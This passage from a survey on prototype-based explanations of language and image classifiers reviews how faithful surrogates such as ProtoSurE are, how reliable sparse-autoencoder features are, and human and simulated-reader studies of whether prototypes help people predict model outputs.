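The target models were two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the tasks covered film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia topics and consumer complaints. On average, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the target model 89.6% of the time. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopedia topics to 98.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews. For one of the Llama models, 128 hotel reviews were enough for 96.5% agreement.

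The researchers compared ProtoSurE with four standard methods that score each word's influence, including integrated gradients, and added up the word scores for each sentence. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the target's confidence fell. Across three of the targets, confidence fell by an average of 0.192 for ProtoSurE and 0.138 for integrated gradients. On six such measures over all four targets, ProtoSurE had an average rank of 1.55, ahead of integrated gradients at 2.46.

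ProtoSurE therefore seems good at finding the sentences that influence the target model. Its advantage was tiny for GPT-4o-mini, which was tested only on hotel reviews. Deleting the sentences ProtoSurE chose lowered that model's confidence by 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the sentences GPT-4o-mini itself named.

#### Why agreement is not enough

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. If two classifiers are each right 95% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of texts. High agreement on easy reviews is therefore weak evidence of shared reasoning. Agreement on the target's mistakes would be more informative, because a surrogate that only learned the task would tend to get those texts right.

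Wei and colleagues' experiments show that the prototypes depend little on the target's internals. Average agreement with the targets stayed between 88.8% and 89.5% across five encoders. Since prototypes in five different vector spaces imitated the targets almost equally well, high agreement doesn't show which space, if any, resembles the target's representations. Information about influential words, the only part of ProtoSurE that comes from inside the target, improved agreement by less than one percentage point.

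The deletion tests check which sentences affect the target but never use the prototypes, so they don't fill this gap. To show that Llama compares a review with typical praise for breakfast, researchers would have to find a matching pattern in Llama's hidden states and change it. ProtoSurE's answer also differs from the target's in roughly one case in ten, and its explanation then supports an answer that the target didn't give.

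### Sparse-autoencoder features read as prototypes

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way to look for readable units inside a finished language model. A reader could easily mistake the five texts that most activate a feature for the nearest examples of a prototype.

The top texts for a feature are its extreme cases, while the texts nearest to a well-grounded prototype should resemble it as a whole. Suppose a feature points in the direction (1, 0) and is active in texts with hidden states (9, 1), (2, 6) and (2, −6). The first text ranks highest, with an activation of 9. The feature is only a small part of the other two, which have little in common because their states point in nearly opposite directions, so no single prototype could lie close to all three texts.

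Ley and colleagues mention archetypal sparse autoencoders, which keep each dictionary vector close to a mixture of real activations. This makes a feature more like a prototype, though a mixture of several real activations may not resemble any of them.

#### How reliable are the features?

AxBench is an unusually direct test of feature descriptions because its 500 concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Each feature should therefore be a good detector of the concept in its description. Rumbelow reports that these features scored only 0.755 on average, compared with 0.911 for features chosen using labeled texts. A convincing description can therefore point to the wrong feature for detecting a concept.

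A feature can also fail when someone rewords the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines autoencoders that keep only the $k$ strongest activations. It finds that features that look clear on their top texts can disappear in paraphrases, especially if the features are rare. For example, if the weakest surviving activation is 0.49, a feature at 0.50 is part of the explanation, but a paraphrase that lowers it to 0.48 removes it, even though the hidden state has hardly changed. The paper finds that a feature's distance from the cutoff predicts such failures, and that training the autoencoder to rank features similarly across paraphrases reduces them.

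Repeating the training can also produce different features. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), similar performance doesn't guarantee that two autoencoders have learned the same features. This makes it risky to treat a feature as a category that the language model itself uses. A feature's top texts may also suggest different meanings in different collections, judging by Bolukbasi and colleagues' findings about BERT.

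*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and lowered the priority of research on them. Prototypes have had much less scrutiny, so their shorter list of known failures is not evidence that they are more reliable. PRISM also keeps only its $k$ strongest activations, so rewording a sentence could likewise remove prototypes from an explanation. Running the paraphrase test on PRISM would show whether clustering protects against this.

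## Do prototypes of text help people understand a model?

A prototype can be close to real cases and strongly affect the output, but readers may still learn nothing about the model from it. Few researchers have tested prototypes of text on readers, and their results give only weak evidence that prototypes help people predict what a model will do.

Researchers have measured whether people like an explanation, whether they do a task better with it, and whether they can predict the model's output. Only the last of these measures understanding of the model. People may like a list of similar reviews because it is easy to read. They may also get better at spotting propaganda because the examples show what propaganda looks like. They can do both without learning anything about how the classifier works.

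### Do people like the explanations?

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people about ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review to a prototype, and ProSeNet, which matches the whole review. Forty-two of them were non-technical users from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The others had at least a master's degree and knew how such networks work.

In ten questions per system, participants chose the prototype that best fitted a text. The options were the system's own match, two random prototypes and "none of the above". Participants chose ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than ProSeNet's and rated them as easier to choose. This suggests that ProtoryNet's matches are more plausible, but the questions didn't test whether people can predict ProtoryNet's outputs.

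Another task came closer to testing understanding. Participants saw three wrong predictions and had to find the prototype responsible for each. In one, ProtoryNet had classified an angry review of a car repair as positive because it matched "Unbelievable!" to the prototype "but eh". Technical users did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, while the difference for non-technical users was not significant. However, the car repair question showed a sentiment score beside each prototype (0.005, 0.198 and 0.683). Participants could answer it correctly by choosing the only score above 0.5, without reading the prototypes.

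Wei and colleagues say people can understand the explanations from ProtoSurE, their surrogate for large language models. They evaluated ProtoSurE with automatic measures and worked examples but did not test it with readers.

Even good ratings from readers would be weak evidence that prototypes help people understand a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five kinds of explanation and found no sign that people's ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the best ratings but didn't clearly improve people's predictions of the model's behavior.

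### Do people do the task better?

Das and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers in the United States whether sentences from news articles contained propaganda. They collected 540 responses on 20 sentences, half of which ProtoTEx had misclassified, and warned participants about this error rate. The explanation was five training sentences, one for each of the most influential prototypes.

Participants were right 59% of the time without help and 44% of the time when shown five random training sentences. When they saw ProtoTEx's prediction and its explanation, their accuracy was 84% on sentences that ProtoTEx had classified correctly and 26% on sentences it had misclassified. Over all 20 sentences, participants with explanations did worse than those without help.

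Das and colleagues also reweighted the responses to simulate a classifier that is right 75% of the time. Participants who saw its predictions and explanations would score 67%, 8 points better than without help, but someone who copied the classifier would score 75%. No group saw the predictions without the examples, so we can't tell whether the examples contributed to the gain.

### Can people predict the model's output?

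In a second task, Das and colleagues asked participants to predict ProtoTEx's decision. Participants were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. They could also answer "no idea", and did so 8% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% with random ones. Without these answers, accuracy was about 54% with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones. The prototypes seem to have made people more willing to guess without making their guesses more accurate.

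Xie and colleagues report much higher figures for proto-lm. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks, and the table shows how often they reproduced the model's answer. LIME, like integrated gradients, scores each word's influence on the output.

| Explanation | Film-review sentiment | Does a sentence answer a question? |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
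| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

These results are weak evidence that prototypes help people understand the model. Proto-lm classifies about 97% of such film reviews correctly, so a worker could usually match its answer by judging the review and ignoring the explanation. The explanation could also reveal the answer. In the sample questionnaire, workers have to say whether the model's decision was positive or negative, and all five matched reviews are labelled "positive". Workers probably relied on these labels, which would explain why they scored below the 50% expected from guessing when shown random prototypes.

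The comparison with LIME has a further problem, because the question in the sample questionnaire for prototypes is about the model's decision, while the one for LIME is about the sentiment of the review. Proto-lm also leads LIME on film reviews by only about four of 150 judgments.

#### A test that doesn't give away the answer

Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid most of these problems. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a slightly edited version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The model got half of the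 test cases wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the correct answers.

The data were excerpts from film reviews and records of people's personal details. The model used the personal details to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The prototype explanation showed the most similar training case and the features that mattered most to the match.

| Responses included | Accuracy before | Change with prototypes, in points | 95% margin |
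|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +3.7 | ±9.7 |
| Income records, both tests | 70.7% | +1.7 | ±10.1 |
| New inputs, both kinds of data | 69.7% | −2.6 | ±9.6 |
| Edited inputs, both kinds of data | 63.1% | +9.5 | ±8.6 |

Only the improvement on edited inputs is statistically significant. A similar case could plausibly help people predict how a small edit affects one answer, even if it doesn't teach them how the model behaves in general. But the result combines reviews with income records, so it isn't evidence about text specifically. It is also one of 20 comparisons across the five methods, and only two of those were significant, when about one would be by chance.

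The prototype model in this study was also unusually easy to explain because it scored each class by its single closest prototype. Proto-lm adds up contributions from hundreds of prototypes, so its users see a smaller part of the calculation.

### What the image studies found

Researchers have tested prototypes of images on far more people than prototypes of text. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers to compare four explanation methods. They used bird species, which most people can't identify, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

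In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Struski and colleagues later repeated this with InfoDisent, using 60 participants for each dataset. The table also includes Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions of an image instead of showing prototypes.

| Explanation | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
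| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |

Struski and colleagues conclude that InfoDisent's users were less overconfident than people guessing at random. The ImageNet result fits this conclusion, but participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions about birds.

Kim and colleagues showed participants four possible predictions with their explanations and asked them to pick the correct one. Participants using ProtoPNet did so 54.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those using Grad-CAM and 25% for guessing. The test used only images that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether prototypes help people find errors.

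Struski and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can predict the model's choices. They showed participants explanations for the model's two most likely classes and asked which one the model had chosen. Participants were right 64.7% of the time on birds and 59.3% on ImageNet. In a similar earlier study that they cite, people using ProtoPNet were right 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Prototypes of images can therefore help people predict a model's choice, but the benefit is modest and depends on the method.

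*ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures of prototypes, used an easier test. Participants saw an image and two explanations, one built from the model's most active classes and one from random classes, and chose which matched the image better. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, but they could have succeeded by comparing pictures, without knowing how the model decides.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched part of the image. These ratings had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was only 0.06. These results are consistent with the mismatches Hoffmann and colleagues found.

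*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, so participants didn't see the calculation as the model performs it. It also argues that people rate vague qualities unreliably on a fine scale. These objections weaken the similarity results most. Showing the scores might have helped participants pick the right class, but it might also have let them ignore the prototypes.

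Participants valued the explanations despite their limited benefit. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing how well they had done, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.8 before.

### What should carry over to text?

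Misplaced trust very likely carries over to text prototypes, because ProtoTEx's users also followed its wrong predictions, even after a warning about its error rate. The disagreement about similarity probably does too, since a match between two texts is often ambiguous.

Reading time is likely to be a bigger problem for text than for images. The ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM, even though Kim and colleagues had already removed most technical details from the ProtoPNet explanations. People can often compare two image patches at a glance, but they have to read passages one by one. If a language model explained one token with 16 prototypes and illustrated each with five 30-word passages, people would have to read 2,400 words, which takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute. Short labels would save time, but people would then rely on them and might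 never check the passages.

Understanding is also harder to measure with text, because most people can judge a film review without help but can't identify a bird species. A comparable text study would need a task that participants can't easily do themselves, or many cases in which the model is wrong.

### Can language models replace the readers?

Some researchers use a second model as the reader and measure how well it predicts the first model's answers with and without explanations. Yordanov and colleagues instead asked a language model whether explanations of the Prototype Transformer's channels looked clear, but a reader may see a clear theme and still be unable to predict the output.

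There is some evidence that simulated readers rank explanations as people do. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained small models to repeat part of Hase and Bansal's experiment.

| Explanation | People | Simulated reader, 16 training examples | Simulated reader, 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Anchors (simple rules) | 75.8% | 89.2% | 93.7% |
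| LIME | 81.9% | 94.2% | 100% |

The order is the same, but the simulated readers were far more accurate than people. The human figures match those for income records, so they don't support using simulated readers for text. The experiment also left out the prototype method.

*ConSim* (2025) uses large language models as readers of text explanations. It states that these models don't replace human studies, although the conclusions from the two tend to correlate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on a similar correlation when it uses a model's prediction scores to estimate how useful explanations are to people.

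Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give strong reasons to doubt such scores. They repeated and extended the ConSim experiments with four language models as readers. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 70%, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations usually improved the scores only slightly, and with Llama-3.1-8B the pattern reversed.

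The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. One explanation linked the class "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The simulated reader scored 71.2% on average with either explanation. Explanations helped most with classes that were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1" to keep readers from solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. Their fake explanation, which only revealed the real name behind each label, outscored every genuine explanation they compared it with.

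Poché and colleagues didn't test prototypes, but prototypes of text would probably have the same problem. If the training text shown for "Class_1" is "utterly absorbing", a language model can infer that the class means "positive" and classify the next review itself. They recommend including more of the classifier's errors and comparing every method with an explanation that reveals only the labels. Both precautions would also improve studies with people.

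Simulated readers are useful for finding flaws in a test before people take it, but they may save less money than expected. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on 50 participants in one of their Grad-CAM studies, and found that the main obstacles were the time and skill needed to design the study. The choice of participants also matters. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, who may read explanations differently from the general public. A language model is an even less typical reader because it can process 80 passages without getting tired or bored.
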